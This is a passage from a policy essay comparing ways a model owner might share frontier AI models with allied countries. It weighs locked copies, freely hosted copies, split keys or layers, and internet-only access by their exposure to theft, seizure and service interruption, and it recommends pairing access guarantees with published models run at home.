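| Full copies with the owner's locks | The whole model, if the locks fail | The owner | The other sites carry on |
| Full copies that hosts run freely | Nothing that it does not already have | Every host | The other sites carry on |
| Split copies | A part, or the whole model if its site is running it unprotected | Nobody, as long as the parts stay separate | The model may stop for everyone |
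| Access over the internet, without weights | Local users' accounts and records | The owner | Users lose access if the site was the only one |

A single site is the easiest to guard against spies but the most exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual. Encrypted backups elsewhere would let the owner restart the service on other chips after an attack, but would not keep it running during one.

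Locked copies in several countries bring speed and resilience but give the hosts no independence, so an owner who stations them accepts the risk of seizure mostly for convenience. Commercial pressure still favours this arrangement. *CloakLM* notes that companies run models on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, and that the same weights can serve millions of requests without changing. The weights will therefore often still be worth taking even if a thief needs weeks to get at them.

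Of the copies discussed here, only those that the hosts run freely would have survived the American order of June 2026. Such copies are reasonable for a model whose leak would do little harm. An owner could, for example, keep its newest model at home and give allies a six-month-old one. The older model might be little better than the published models, and an ally might then prefer to download one of those, unless it distrusts software from China. The owner would also lose the ability to correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but cannot make anyone who has downloaded the weights install an update.

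Splitting the key is the best way to store a jointly owned model that its owners seldom need, but it gives little protection to a model in daily use. Splitting the model's layers between countries protects it better, but lets any of those countries stop the service. If two sites must both work and each has a 1 per cent chance of a shutdown in a given year, the chance of an interruption is almost 2 per cent. With a full copy at each site, it would be 0.01 per cent.

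Access without weights is the safest arrangement for the owner, but its great weakness is that the owner can end it. Because published models lag only a short way behind closed ones, a cut-off would set back an ally that keeps a published model ready on its own chips by perhaps four to eight months, but would not leave it without AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers combine negotiated guarantees of access with the ability to run models at home and published models as a hedge.

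For most allies in late 2026 this is probably the best choice, since it puts no closed weights at risk and makes the worst case bearable. It is least suitable for countries whose network defences depend on abilities that only the newest closed models have. Any country that relies on it needs to buy the chips and practise the switch before a crisis, and to reconsider if the published models start to fall further behind closed ones.
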